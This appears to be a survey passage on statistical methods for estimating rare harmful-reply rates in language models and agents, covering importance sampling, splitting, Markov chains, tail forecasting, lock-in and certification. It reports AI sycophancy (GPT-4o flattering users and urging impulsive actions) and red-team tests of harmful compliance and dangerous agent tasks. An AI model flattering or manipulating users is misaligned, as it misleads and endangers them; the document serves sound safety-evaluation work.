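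On Qwen 3 4B, a small open model, the method matched direct sampling with up to 30 times fewer replies. The test used harmful requests that the model had never complied with in 100 replies, and the task was to separate those it complied with at least once in 100,000 replies from those it never complied with. This tests how well the method ranks prompts by risk. Estimates that were all ten times too low could score just as well, so the factor of 30 does not show that the estimated rates are accurate. The method also beat importance sampling, but the importance sampling drew replies directly from the less safe model, without tuning the proposal.

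The line can also give the wrong rate if the two models produce different forms of harm. In the example with forms A and B, suppose the less safe model often produces A but produces B no more often than the target does. Moving towards the less safe model then makes only A more common. The line through those measurements extrapolates to A's rate of 1 per million, and the tester misses B, which accounts for nine-tenths of the target's harm.

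*Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) reduces the number of replies that need grading. Its main example is a model fine-tuned to write code that compares secret tokens without leaking information through its running time. The researchers first fitted a line to four blends, using 4,096 replies in total. The resulting estimates were within a factor of about 2.5 of rates that had taken about 87 times as many replies to count directly, though the researchers attribute part of this accuracy to luck.

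Their full method, ALE, grades replies from only one blend and gets the slope from the token probabilities. If $P(\alpha)$ is the total probability of harmful replies, then

$$\frac{d}{d\alpha}\log P(\alpha)=\frac{1}{P(\alpha)}\sum_{y\ \text{harmful}}p_\alpha(y)\,\frac{d}{d\alpha}\log p_\alpha(y).$$

The right-hand side is the average, over harmful replies, of how fast each reply's log-probability changes with $\alpha$. Both models' token probabilities are enough to compute this average, so a single batch of harmful replies gives both a rate and a slope. ALE chooses a blend by scanning several, without grading any replies.

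In 37 of 41 cases, the estimate was within a factor of three of the directly measured rate. Some rates were as low as 1 in 100,000. Measuring a rate that low directly can take hundreds of thousands of replies, while ALE takes about 1,000 graded replies. Reichherzer and colleagues also tried importance sampling on the same batches. It was more accurate than extrapolation for short pieces of code, whose failures take a single form. For longer functions, whose failures take several forms, importance sampling sometimes made large errors that extrapolation avoided.

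Blending makes the log-odds between any two next tokens change linearly with $\alpha$, but Reichherzer and colleagues point out that this does not generally make the logarithm of the failure rate linear, so a straight-line relationship is still an assumption.

### Splitting a rare event into commoner steps

Multilevel splitting needs no less safe model. It requires a severity score that increases as a reply gets closer to the harmful event. If $s_1<s_2<\dots<s_K$ are thresholds and the last one marks harm, then

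$$\Pr(\text{score}\ge s_K)=\Pr(\text{score}\ge s_1)\prod_{k=2}^{K}\Pr(\text{score}\ge s_k\mid\text{score}\ge s_{k-1}).$$

A probability of one in a million can be written as a product of six probabilities of one in ten. If each of the six is estimated from 1,000 independent samples, their relative variances add up to about $6\times0.009=0.054$, which gives a relative standard error of 23%. Direct sampling would need 18.5 million samples to reach the same precision as these 6,000. *SCARCE* (2026) notes that structural engineers have long used this decomposition, which they call subset simulation.

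The difficulty is to get samples that have already passed a threshold. Language models write from left to right, so one solution is to copy promising partial replies and let the model continue each copy. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, adapt a method from molecular simulation that does this. It starts with many empty replies of equal weight and repeats these steps:

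1. The original model extends each partial reply by a fixed number of tokens.
2. The algorithm groups partial replies that seem about equally likely to end in harm.
3. It gives each group a number of places and fills them by drawing from the group at random, in proportion to weight.
4. It divides the group's total weight equally among the places.

Suppose a group contains one partial reply with a weight of 0.01 and receives ten places. The algorithm makes ten copies with a weight of 0.001 each, and the model continues them independently. At the end, the estimate of $h$ is the total weight of the harmful replies.

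The estimate is correct on average even when the grouping is poor, though poor grouping increases its variance. In a group with total weight $W$ and $k$ places, a partial reply of weight $w$ receives $kw/W$ copies on average, each with weight $W/k$, so its expected total weight is still $w$. Copies of one partial reply share a beginning, so several harmful endings from the same ancestor are dependent evidence, like several harmful turns in one bad stretch.

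In one experiment, a small story-writing model produced a toxic story about 1.24 times in 100,000. Liu and colleagues ran each version of their method 40 times with 14,336 stories per run. The best version grouped stories by the model's internal activity early in each story and by toxicity score later. It was as precise as direct sampling with 2.16 times as many stories. Grouping by toxicity score alone was only as precise as direct sampling with 0.38 times as many stories, because early text often contains too little evidence of how the story will end for the score to be useful.

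Even the best version was imprecise in a single run. With a factor of 2.16, 14,336 stories are equivalent to about 31,000 direct ones, and a direct sample of that size would contain at least one toxic story only about 32% of the time. The reference rate of 1.24 per 100,000 is also uncertain. It rests on about 13 toxic stories in a million, and its exact 95% interval is roughly 0.7 to 2.1 per 100,000. The small differences between several methods' average errors are therefore weak evidence of which is more accurate.

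The same toxic-story experiment also tested Angell and colleagues' method and twisted sequential Monte Carlo. Sequential Monte Carlo also grows many partial replies in parallel, reweighting and redrawing them as they grow. The twisted version, which *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (2024) applies to language models, steers each step toward the kind of finished reply being sought. Liu, Wu, Summa and Zheng extended it earlier in 2026 in *Adaptive Multilevel Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo for Rare Events Estimation in Language Models*. Judging by the spread between runs, Angell and colleagues' method was only roughly 0.6 times as precise as direct sampling, and the twisted method roughly 0.5 times. The savings in Angell and colleagues' own tests therefore may not hold for a different model and kind of harm.

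Weighted Ensemble has a clearer advantage if the definition of harm changes after the test. For another prompt, Liu and colleagues lowered the toxicity threshold and recalculated the estimates from the old samples. The lower threshold raised the reference rate from 4.4 to 28.9 per 100,000. The two methods that use proposals gave results about 60% too low, because their proposals had concentrated on the original, narrower event. Four versions of Weighted Ensemble had errors of 1% to 14%.

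### Samplers with their own mixing time

Another way to sample rare replies is to run a Markov chain whose stationary distribution favours them. In *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) did this to estimate how often TinyStories-8M, a small model trained on children's stories, writes text that is very hard to read. They measured readability with a standard score, $\phi$.

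Each state of their chain is a complete story. At each step, the sampler cuts the story at some point and the model writes a new ending. The Metropolis–Hastings rule then accepts or rejects the new version so that the chain's stationary distribution is

$$p_\lambda(y)=\frac{p(y)\,e^{-\lambda\phi(y)}}{Z(\lambda)},$$

where $Z(\lambda)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. A negative $\lambda$ favours stories with high scores. Dorman and colleagues used 20 values of $\lambda$ and generated about 8 million stories, then combined the results by a form of importance sampling to recover probabilities under the original model. For about the same number of tokens as 4.2 million direct samples, this reached probabilities several orders of magnitude smaller.

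The sampler's mixing time is separate from that of any conversation. Successive stories share a beginning, and the sampler repeats the whole story when it rejects a change, so 8 million stories provide only as much information as far fewer independent ones. Dorman and colleagues discarded the first 10% of each chain as burn-in. They also discarded every value of $\lambda$ for which the Gelman–Rubin statistic, which compares variation between chains with variation within them, was 1.1 or more. About 7 million stories remained.

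Even with these precautions, some of the smallest probabilities changed by nearly their own size when Dorman and colleagues compared estimates from half of each chain with those from the full length. They conclude that these estimates are probably of the right order of magnitude but could change substantially with longer chains. They recommend lengthening the chains before adding new ones, because more chains of the same length reduce the variance but not the bias from starting points.

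Favouring rare replies can slow the mixing. Suppose a chain must pass through ordinary replies to get from harmful form A to harmful form B. Strongly favouring harmful replies makes those ordinary replies rare in the chain. If the chain crosses on average once in 50,000 steps, a chain of 40,000 steps has a 45% chance of never leaving the form in which it started. If every chain starts in form A and none crosses, the Gelman–Rubin statistic will not reveal that they all missed form B.

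*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) combines multilevel splitting with a Markov chain that moves through a model's internal activations. The chain's target is a distribution fitted to those activations. If the fit is inaccurate, even a chain that mixes perfectly will converge to the wrong distribution, so the usual guarantee that estimates are correct on average holds only as far as the fit is accurate.

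A yes-or-no verdict is also a poor guide for a sampler, because nearly all changes to a harmless reply leave the verdict at "no". Dorman and colleagues say that such cases need a smoother score that correlates with the event of interest. But such a score can lead the sampler to unexpected outputs. Many of the hardest-to-read stories in their study consisted largely of one syllable repeated dozens of times.

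### From one prompt to a whole distribution

*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2025), by Wu and Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, is an early study of rare outputs across a distribution of inputs, first released in 2024. It defines low probability estimation as estimating how often a model's output has some property when that happens too rarely for random sampling to work. Wu and Hilton used transformers with one, two or four layers and estimated how often the next token would be one particular token. The inputs were strings of independently drawn tokens. They always took the model's most probable next token, so all the randomness came from the inputs.

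Wu and Hilton used about 4.3 billion samples to measure the true probabilities, which lay between 1 in a billion and 1 in 100,000. Each estimation method could run the model only 65,536 times. Importance sampling over inputs performed best. One version of it used a Markov chain to search for inputs that favoured the target token, so it needed a burn-in period.

Wu and Hilton also tried activation extrapolation, which fits a distribution to the model's internal activations and estimates the probability from its tail. One version splits each activation into two uncorrelated parts and treats the parts as independent. Recombining them turns 65,536 samples into 65,536², or about 4.3 billion, artificial ones. Activation extrapolation was less accurate than importance sampling but better than guessing a constant. Wu and Hilton remained interested in it because, unlike importance sampling, it doesn't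 require finding an input that causes the rare output.

Jones and colleagues worked with prompts more like real requests. They call $h$ the elicitation probability of a query and forecast the highest value among many more queries than they tested. Under fairly general conditions, the highest values in a large sample follow one of three standard patterns. Jones and colleagues assume the one named after Gumbel and convert each $h$ into a score,

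$$\psi=-\log(-\log h).$$

For high scores, the logarithm of the share of queries that score above $\psi$ is then approximately a straight line, $a\psi+b$. They fit this line to the ten highest scores in the test. The value of $\psi$ at which the line equals $\log(1/n)$ estimates the score that one query in $n$ exceeds.

Suppose that in a test of 1,000 queries, the fitted line gives $h$ of 1 in a million at the top 1% of queries and 1 in 10,000 at the top 0.1%. Between these two points, $-\log h$ falls by a third, from 13.8 to 9.2. Under the Gumbel pattern, it falls by a third again with each further tenfold increase in queries.

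| How rare the query is | Its chance of a harmful reply | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1 in a million | Test |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | Test |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 460 | Forecast |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 60 | Forecast |

If this pattern held at every scale, the overall rate would be about 1.3 per million. About nine-tenths of that rate would come from queries rarer than 1 in 1,000, and a test of this size contains only about one such query. The average over the tested queries would therefore usually be far too low, even if the tester knew each query's $h$ exactly.

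Jones and colleagues tested their forecasts on model-written queries that sought dangerous chemical or biological information. When they forecast from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true highest $h$. Across a wider range of test sizes, 72% were. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, while a simpler method that fits a log-normal distribution to all the queries was too low 72% of the time. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they make a model look safer than it is. The forecasts are also sensitive to which queries happen to be in the test, because they use only ten scores.

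In most of these experiments, $h$ was the probability of one specific harmful reply or keyword, which a tester can calculate from token probabilities without sampling. But real harm can be worded in many ways. In a smaller experiment, Jones and colleagues sampled at least 100 replies per query and checked whether a keyword appeared anywhere in them. They suggest importance sampling as a way to estimate such probabilities with less computation, and Angell and colleagues have since used it for this purpose.

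The forecast assumes that queries are independent and that test queries and real ones come from the same distribution. If similar queries arrive in clusters, $n$ queries provide fewer distinct chances of an extreme value, and the extremal index measures this reduction. A difference between the test and real distributions is a bigger concern, because attackers change their queries in response to the model, and Jones and colleagues did not study such changes. Angell and colleagues' test of forecasts on "unseen queries" was also easier than real use, because they split 7,725 rewordings of 309 requests at random, which would put versions of nearly every request on both sides of the split.

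### Choosing between the methods

A better estimate of $h$ can help more with the overall rate when $\rho$, the chance that a second reply to the same prompt is harmful if the first was, is small, because even an exact $h$ can replace at most $1/\rho$ independent replies. Importance sampling on each prompt could replace up to 1,000 replies if $\rho$ is 0.001, but only two if $\rho$ is 0.5, in which case a tester gains more by oversampling risky prompts.

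A tester can check any of these methods on a failure common enough to count directly before relying on it, but this check can't detect a form of harm that appears only at much lower rates. Deployment simulation doesn't require altering the model or assuming a shape for the tail, but it can't measure rates this low.

| Method | What it estimates | Reported saving | What it needs or assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
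| Importance sampling | $h$ for one prompt | 10 to 20 times fewer replies | Access to weights, and a proposal that produces every important form of harm |
| Logit-path extrapolation | $h$ for one prompt | Up to 30 times fewer replies for ranking prompts | A less safe version that fails in similar ways, and a straight line in the logarithm of the rate |
| ALE | Failure rate on a fixed prompt or set of prompts | About 1,000 graded replies where counting can take hundreds of thousands | Token probabilities from two versions of the model, and a slope that stays about the same |
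| Weighted Ensemble | $h$ for one prompt | About 2 times fewer replies at best in the toxic-story test | A good way to group partial replies |
| Markov chain sampling | Distribution of a score for one prompt | Much smaller probabilities for the same number of tokens | A smooth score, and chains much longer than the sampler's mixing time |
| Low probability estimation | Chance of one output token over random inputs | 65,536 runs of the model for rates as low as one in a billion | An exactly specified input distribution, tested only on very small models |
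| Extreme-value forecasting | Highest $h$ among many queries | 100 times fewer queries, each with a measured $h$ | Independent queries, the same distribution in testing and use, and a Gumbel tail |

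## Long conversations and agent runs that do not return to normal

The calculations for long runs so far assume that an agent that goes wrong eventually recovers, but some agents may not. For example, an agent might write a false assumption into its notes on the first day of a project and rely on it at every later step. To measure such failures, a tester needs many separate runs, because making a few runs longer gives almost no extra information.

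### Runs that settle into different states

When a finite chain has several separate closed sets of states, every run eventually enters one of them and can never leave. If all the states within a set can reach one another, the ergodic theorem applies inside that set. Let $a_j$ be the probability that a run ends up in closed set $j$, and $r_j$ the long-run rate of harm there. Then

$$\text{average of one run}\to r_j\ \text{ with probability } a_j,\qquad \text{average over many runs}\to\sum_j a_j r_j .$$

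Suppose an agent commits to a plan at the start of each run. In 99% of runs the plan is sound and the agent never does harm. In the other 1% it locks into a state where it does harm on 10% of turns. The average rate over runs is $0.01\times0.1$, or 1 in 1,000 turns, but each run's rate is either zero or 1 in 10.

The chance that $n$ runs include no locked one is $0.99^n$, which falls below 5% at 299 runs. The length of each run affects only whether the tester notices that it is locked. Ten turns of a locked run have a 65% chance of containing harm, and 44 turns have a 99% chance, so longer runs add little. A single run of a million turns still has a 99% chance of showing no harm, because that is the chance that it isn't locked.

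Estimating the average rate takes more runs. The formula from the section on measuring dependence, with runs in place of prompts, gives the number of runs needed for a precision of ±50% at 95% confidence.

| Turns per run | Runs needed | Total turns |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15,400 | 15,400 |
| 10 | 2,900 | 29,000 |
| 100 | 1,660 | 166,000 |
| 1,000 | 1,540 | 1.5 million |
| 10,000 | 1,520 | 15 million |

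A tester can look for lock-in by checking whether the runs' time averages keep getting closer together as the runs get longer. They do if the chain is ergodic, but with lock-in the differences stop shrinking. This check works only if the sample includes some locked runs.

No finite test can prove that a run will never recover. If a tester follows 20 locked runs for another 500 turns each and none recovers, the rule of three puts the chance of recovery below 3 in 10,000 per turn, assuming this chance is constant. Bad stretches would then last more than 3,300 turns on average, which is practically the same as lock-in for a service whose runs last 1,000 turns.

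The calculation changes if an agent can lock in at any turn. Suppose the chance is 1 in 100,000 per turn. Every run then locks in eventually, so there is only one closed set, and the share of harmful turns in every run converges to 10%. But over the first 1,000 turns the average rate is about 0.05%, so the long-run rate is about 200 times too high for runs of that length.

### Harm that needs to happen only once

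Some harm is irreversible, such as deleting the only copy of a database, so the main concern is whether it happens at all during a run. Mathematicians call this a first-passage problem because it concerns when a process first reaches a given state.

The hazard $h_t$ is the probability of a harmful act at step $t$, given that there was none before. A run gets through $T$ steps safely only if it gets through each one, so

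$$\Pr(\text{at least one harmful act in } T \text{ steps})=1-\prod_{t=1}^{T}(1-h_t)\approx 1-e^{-(h_1+\dots+h_T)} .$$

If the hazard is constant at $h$, this is $1-(1-h)^T$. If it rises in proportion to the step number, so that $h_t=ct$, the hazards sum to $cT(T+1)/2$, so doubling the run length roughly quadruples the total. The table compares these two patterns with one in which all the risk falls in the first 100 steps.

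| Steps | Constant hazard | Rising hazard | Hazard only in the first 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.0% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 300 | 3.0% | 8.6% | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 9.5% | 63% | 1.0% |
| 10,000 | 63% | over 99.9% | 1.0% |

Neither the overall risk measured in 100-step runs nor the long-run rate distinguishes these agents. If a run stops after its first harmful act, it contains at most one, so the fraction of harmful steps tends to zero in all three columns.

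Suppose a tester has a budget of 300,000 steps. If 3,000 runs of 100 steps are all clean, the chance of harm within 100 steps is below 0.1% with 95% confidence. The chance within 1,000 steps is then below 1% if the hazard is constant, but the limit is 9.5% with the rising hazard. 300 clean runs of 1,000 steps use the same budget and support the 1% limit however the hazard changes during a run.

Real runs differ in length, and many end before any harm occurs. Survival analysis, a branch of statistics, can still use the runs that end early. It estimates the hazard at step $t$ as the number of runs with their first harmful act at that step, divided by the number that reached the step without harm. This works if the reason a run ended is unrelated to its risk. If users left because a conversation was going badly, long conversations would look safer than they are.

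Constant hazard is a doubtful assumption for language models. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) measured how long agents kept waiting instead of eating in a scenario of about 20 simulated minutes. GPT-4o-mini's hazard stayed low and nearly flat, apart from occasional late spikes. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's was concentrated in the first two or three minutes, while Llama 3.1 8B's peaked early and rose again after minute 14. *Time-To-Inconsistency* (2025) applied survival analysis to 36,951 turns from nine models under adversarial questioning and found that the effect of important measures of conversational drift on the hazard varied between turns, whereas the standard Cox model assumes it is constant. Although neither study measured serious harm, both give testers reason to check the shape of the hazard before extrapolating from short runs.

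First passage is also hard to define when no single reply is harmful. A user might split a prohibited request into questions that each look innocent and then combine the answers. Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik (2026), in *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems*, call this conversational risk accumulation. Reading one reply at a time would miss the harm, so the grader needs to read the whole conversation up to each step.

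Testers also need to check that such a grader isn't just reacting to length. Mishra and colleagues found that counting user turns perfectly separated gradual attacks from direct ones in CoSafe, an existing set of conversations that contrasts the two. Every gradual attack had three user turns, while every direct attack had one.

### How long bad behaviour lasts in real models

The clearest sign of lock-in would be runs that start identically, end up in different conditions and stay there. Published experiments show plenty of persistence, but none of those below establishes that lock-in occurs.

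The best-known experiment tested performance on ordinary tasks rather than harmful outputs. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) split 600 instructions into fragments, and a simulated user revealed at most one fragment per turn. Across 15 models and more than 200,000 simulated conversations, performance averaged 39% lower than when the models received the full instruction at once. Models given all the fragments in a single message kept about 95% of their full-instruction performance, so the loss came mainly from spreading the fragments over several turns. Models often guessed at missing details early and then relied too heavily on their first answers.

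Laban and colleagues conclude that models that take a wrong turn "get lost and do not recover", but one of their own experiments shows a partial recovery. On four of the tasks, they restated all the fragments of the instruction in one last message. GPT-4o's score rose from 59.1 to 76.6, compared with 93.0 when it received the full instruction at the start. This recovered about half of the loss, which could not happen if the model were truly locked in. The conversations ended there, so the experiment doesn't show whether the remaining loss would have lasted.

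They also found that the gap between a model's best and worst attempts at the same instruction more than doubled. This could mean that some conversations went wrong early and stayed wrong. But each conversation received only one final score, and four of the six tasks were marked right or wrong. A model that got half its final answers right by luck would also show a large gap.

Later work suggests that much of the loss is avoidable. *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) attributes it to misunderstandings between user and model rather than to a lack of ability, and reports a method that substantially reduces it. In *Found in Conversation*, Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026) trained small models that reached 92% to 100% of their single-turn performance over several turns. They note that even leading models still do worse over several turns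 than in one. A tester therefore has to measure persistence again for each new model.

Repeated pressure can also make answers worse. He, Ramachandran and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling and Predicting Multi-Turn Answer Instability in Large Language Models*, asked models a question and then sent the same challenge, such as "Are you sure?", nine times. They fitted a Markov chain with two states, right and wrong answers. For Gemini 1.5 Flash on mathematics questions, accuracy started at 41.4%, and the fitted chain's stationary accuracy was 25.8%. The lowest accuracy observed in ten turns was 36.4%, so the stationary figure is an extrapolation far beyond the data.

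The fitted chain has answers changing in both directions and drifts towards one stationary distribution, so it could not have revealed lock-in. Any two-state chain with a positive chance of moving each way is irreducible and therefore gives a single long-run accuracy, even if the model has permanently settled on some of its answers.

Simhi, Barez and colleagues (2026), in *Old Habits Die Hard*, fitted similar chains to 20-turn conversations, 100 for each combination of model and dataset. They recorded whether each reply contained a factual error, a refusal or sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). They measured persistence as the sum of the two probabilities of staying in the same state. This sum equals $1+\lambda$, where $\lambda$ is the factor by which the chain's distance from its stationary distribution shrinks at each turn.

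The average sum for three open models was 1.31, so $\lambda$ was 0.31. Refusals persisted most, with $\lambda$ a little under 0.6. On one set of unsafe requests, the models refused 90% of the time after a refusal but only 33% of the time after a reply that was not a refusal. A chain with $\lambda=0.58$ has a relaxation time of 2.4 turns, and only about 7% of the initial difference remains after five turns. That is a weaker effect than Simhi and colleagues' description of the models as trapped by their history suggests. The sums for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 on factual errors and sycophancy ranged from 0.99 to 1.40, which implies an even shorter memory.

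These figures could overstate or understate how long the behaviour lasts. Simhi and colleagues placed similar questions next to each other, so some of the persistence may come from the questions. The persistence largely disappeared when they shuffled the topics, though a separate test on Llama 3.1 8B found that earlier behaviour mattered even when the question was the same. Replies two and three turns back also had some influence, so a chain that uses only the last reply may underestimate the persistence.

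Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, ran 20-turn debates between models on 20 controversial topics. When both speakers were copies of one model, the conversations moved towards a style typical of that model. Claude Haiku 4.5, for example, often commented on the conversation itself. Selected debates repeated with three random seeds ended in similar regions of a map of the texts' meanings.

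The repeated debates are better evidence that the models' regions are separate than the score Ko and Geiping report as further evidence. The score divides the average squared distance between two models' final replies by the spread of one model's own replies, and it exceeded 1 for every model. This does not show separation, because the score is above 1 by construction and two groups with identical distributions would score 2.

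Conversations that start on different topics but reach the same style behave like an ergodic chain, which forgets its starting point. If there were several closed sets, conversations with the same start could end in different sets. Ko and Geiping also summarise an earlier finding by Anthropic that copies of Claude Opus 4, left to talk to each other, drifted into expressions of gratitude and then spiritual, symbolic language in over 90% of conversations. This pattern could be one state that most conversations reach quickly and the rest more slowly, or a closed set that some conversations never enter. To find out, a tester would have to extend the conversations that had not drifted and try to interrupt those that had.

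When different models were paired, their final replies were on average 23.6% closer together than when each model talked to itself. So the partner affects how a conversation ends. But the models were paired this way from the first turn, so the result does not show that a new partner can move a model out of a state it has already reached.

A more direct design measures recovery after a harmful reply. *TAF-MED* (2026), a study of requests from people who intend to treat themselves, follows each scenario for three turns. It separately calculates how often a safe third reply follows an unsafe second one, and how often a model that was safe at first fails later. It computes confidence intervals by resampling whole scenarios. Three turns are too few to distinguish lock-in from a moderately long stretch of unsafe replies, but the same design would work with hundreds of turns.

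### Memory that links conversations

Starting a new conversation normally ends a bad stretch, and the formula for restarting conversations assumes this. But persistent memory can carry the problem into later conversations. If a model saves false information about a user, that information may affect every later conversation until someone deletes it.

Suppose each conversation has a 1 in 10,000 chance of saving a harmful entry, and the model gives a harmful reply in 10% of conversations while the entry exists. Permanent entries cause lock-in. About 1% of users have one after 100 conversations and 9.5% after 1,000, so the rate of harm rises from almost zero to 0.1% and then 0.95% of conversations. If each conversation instead has a 1 in 50 chance of removing the entry, the result is only slow mixing, and the rate of harm levels off at about 0.05% of conversations, with about 0.5% of users affected.

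New test accounts would show almost no harm in either case. The tester therefore has to sample users with realistic histories and treat all of a user's conversations as one run. A replayed conversation also has to include whatever the model had saved about the user at the time.

None of the experiments described above carried memory from one conversation to the next, so they don't show how long such effects last. A tester could measure this by copying the saved memory from accounts where harm occurred into two groups of test accounts, deleting the suspected entry in one group, and comparing the two groups' later conversations. The grader also needs access to earlier conversations, because a user could spread the parts of a prohibited request across several of them.

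### Certifying the risk of a conversation

Researchers have begun to publish upper limits on the chance of harm over a whole conversation or task, often calling this certification. The assumptions behind these limits differ widely.

In *How Catastrophic Is Your LLM?*, Wang, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) use a Markov process to describe the user, not the model. For each of 68 dangerous goals in chemistry, biology and cybercrime, they collected 100 related questions and linked those with similar meanings. A simulated user moves through the questions at random. In one version, the user moves towards the dangerous goal after an answer and away from it after a refusal. A grader then checks whether any reply reveals the prohibited information.

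The statistical guarantee is simple because every conversation starts afresh. The researchers drew 50 conversations for each goal and type of user and calculated an exact 95% interval for the chance of a catastrophic reply. The interval is valid however the model behaves within a conversation, even if lock-in occurs, but it applies only to these simulated users and this grader.

Fifty conversations is also a small sample: even if all of them are clean, the interval extends to 7.1%, and lowering that limit to 1% takes 368 clean conversations. With 68 goals and four types of simulated user, each model has 272 intervals, and up to about 14 of them could be expected to exclude the true value. The method is more informative about unsafe models. For DeepSeek-R1, the typical interval for cybercrime under one type of user ran from 72% to 94%.

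Liu, Chong and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence*, bound the probability of first passage against an attacker who adapts to each reply. If the next turn is safe with probability at least $p$ from every safe state, whatever the attacker does, then $k$ turns are all safe with probability at least $p^k$. The hazard can vary, provided it never exceeds $1-p$.

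They try to improve on this with a property called safety persistence. Let $\beta$ be the guaranteed chance that the next turn is safe and also keeps at least a set fraction of the conversation's distance from unsafe states. They present $\beta^k$ as a better limit when $\beta$ is larger than $p$, which can't happen if both numbers are exact and cover the same states and attacks, because every turn that meets the stricter condition for $\beta$ also meets the condition for $p$. They also group similar conversation states and set a limit for each group. This can help much only if conversations can't reach the riskiest group or can't stay there.

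The resulting guarantees are weak. For GPT-4o, the certified chance of staying safe was 55% over five turns and 32% over ten. In tests with gradually escalating attacks, the model stayed safe in 78% of five-turn conversations and 62% of ten-turn conversations. The guarantee covers only attackers who change a few characters in each message, so it does not apply to the escalating attacks.

Liu, Chong and colleagues used 100 samples for each group of states. Even if all 100 were clean, they would show only that $p$ is at least 97% with 95% confidence, which guarantees only a 55% chance of staying safe over 20 turns. Certifying 99% safety over 20 turns would take about 6,000 clean single-turn tests, all from the most dangerous safe state, which nobody knows how to identify. About 300 clean 20-turn conversations, which contain the same number of turns, would also support a 99% claim. The tester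 wouldn't need to find that state, but the claim would hold only for users like those in the test.

### Certifying an agent's repeated attempts

In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) consider a dangerous task with several milestones that an agent must pass in order, such as obtaining a server and then installing software on it. A tester lets the agent attempt each milestone separately, from a starting point prepared for that milestone. In real use, the agent may make many attempts, and the risk depends on how much progress it loses when it fails.

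Let $B$ be the number of attempts at individual milestones, $k$ the number of milestones and $p_i$ the chance of passing milestone $i$. If every failure sends the agent back to the start, it can finish only through an unbroken series of $k$ successes. The series can begin at $B-k+1$ different points, so the chance of finishing is at most

$$(B-k+1)\,p_1p_2\cdots p_k .$$

If the agent keeps its progress, the $k$ successes can be spread over any of the $B$ attempts. The factor in front becomes the number of ways to choose $k$ attempts out of $B$, which is usually far larger.

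The researchers apply this to a published test in which two early Gemini models failed all ten attempts at each of four milestones. These 40 failures limit how large the four probabilities can be together, at 97.5% confidence. In the worst case for the formula above, each probability is about 8.8%, and their product is about 6 in 100,000. If the agent must start again after a failure, the formula puts the chance of finishing below 1% for up to 169 attempts, and a more exact computer calculation extends this to 185. If the agent keeps its progress, the same 40 failures are enough to establish the 1% limit for only 10 attempts. Establishing it for 169 would require about 750 tests without a success.

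The gap widens for longer campaigns. With four milestones, a million attempts and a limit of 1 in 10,000, the tester needs about 1,200 clean tests if failure erases all progress, but 16 million if it erases none. Agents that save files or keep notes between attempts are closer to the second case.

The guarantee requires that the agent can't skip a milestone or find another route, and that after any history, its chance of passing the next milestone is no higher than it was in the test. The clean tests do not check these conditions. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues cite earlier work by Højmark and colleagues showing that estimates built from milestones can understate how often agents complete the whole task.

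Lock-in violates the condition on history. Suppose that in 1% of runs the agent enters a state in which it passes all four milestones, and that in the other runs it passes none. Each milestone tested from a fresh start then has a 1% success rate. Multiplying the four rates gives a 1 in 100 million chance that the agent completes the task, but the true chance is 1 in 100. A tester who does 40 complete runs has a 67% chance of missing the problem, and would need about 300 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

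## When the service changes and has no single long-run rate

An agent that gets stuck in a bad state still follows fixed transition probabilities, so a tester can measure them by starting many runs. A deployed service's probabilities change over time as the company changes the model and the software around it, users bring different requests, and people react to what the model did before. A rate measured in March may therefore not describe the service in June.

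The long-run rate may not exist. Suppose a service alternates between periods with 1 and 10 harmful replies per 100,000, and each period lasts twice as long as the one before. The average since launch is about 7 per 100,000 at the end of every high-rate period and about 4 at the end of every low-rate period, so it never converges. Adding the calendar date to the state would restore a fixed transition rule, but the chain would then never visit the same state twice, so the ergodic theorem would not apply.

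### Changes by the provider

In an early example, *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) found that GPT-4's accuracy at recognising prime numbers fell from 84% in its March 2023 version to 51% in its June version. Those versions had different labels, but in the more recent cases below, the model's name stayed the same.

On Thursday 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the updated model flattered users, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. The company changed the system prompt (the instructions that precede every conversation) late on Sunday and began a full rollback on Monday, which took about 24 hours. Within six days, ChatGPT had run on the old model, the new model, the new model with a different system prompt, and a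 mixture of versions during the rollback. OpenAI's offline evaluations had generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it, but none of the pre-release evaluations specifically tracked sycophancy. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time. A change to the default model affects many users at once, so sampling more users doesn't average out its effect.

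Serving software can change a model's behaviour while the model stays the same. Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) describes a fault that, from 5 August 2025, sent about 0.8% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers configured for a longer context window. A routine load-balancing change on 29 August greatly increased that share. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) puts it at 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), the company's incident record, dates the end of the problem to 4 September, although the fix did not reach every platform until 18 September.

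The affected share varied widely by platform. It peaked at 0.18% on Amazon Bedrock and stayed below 0.0004% on Google Cloud's Vertex AI, but about 30% of the users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one misrouted message. Once a request had gone to the wrong server, follow-up messages were likely to go there too, so poor replies clustered within conversations.

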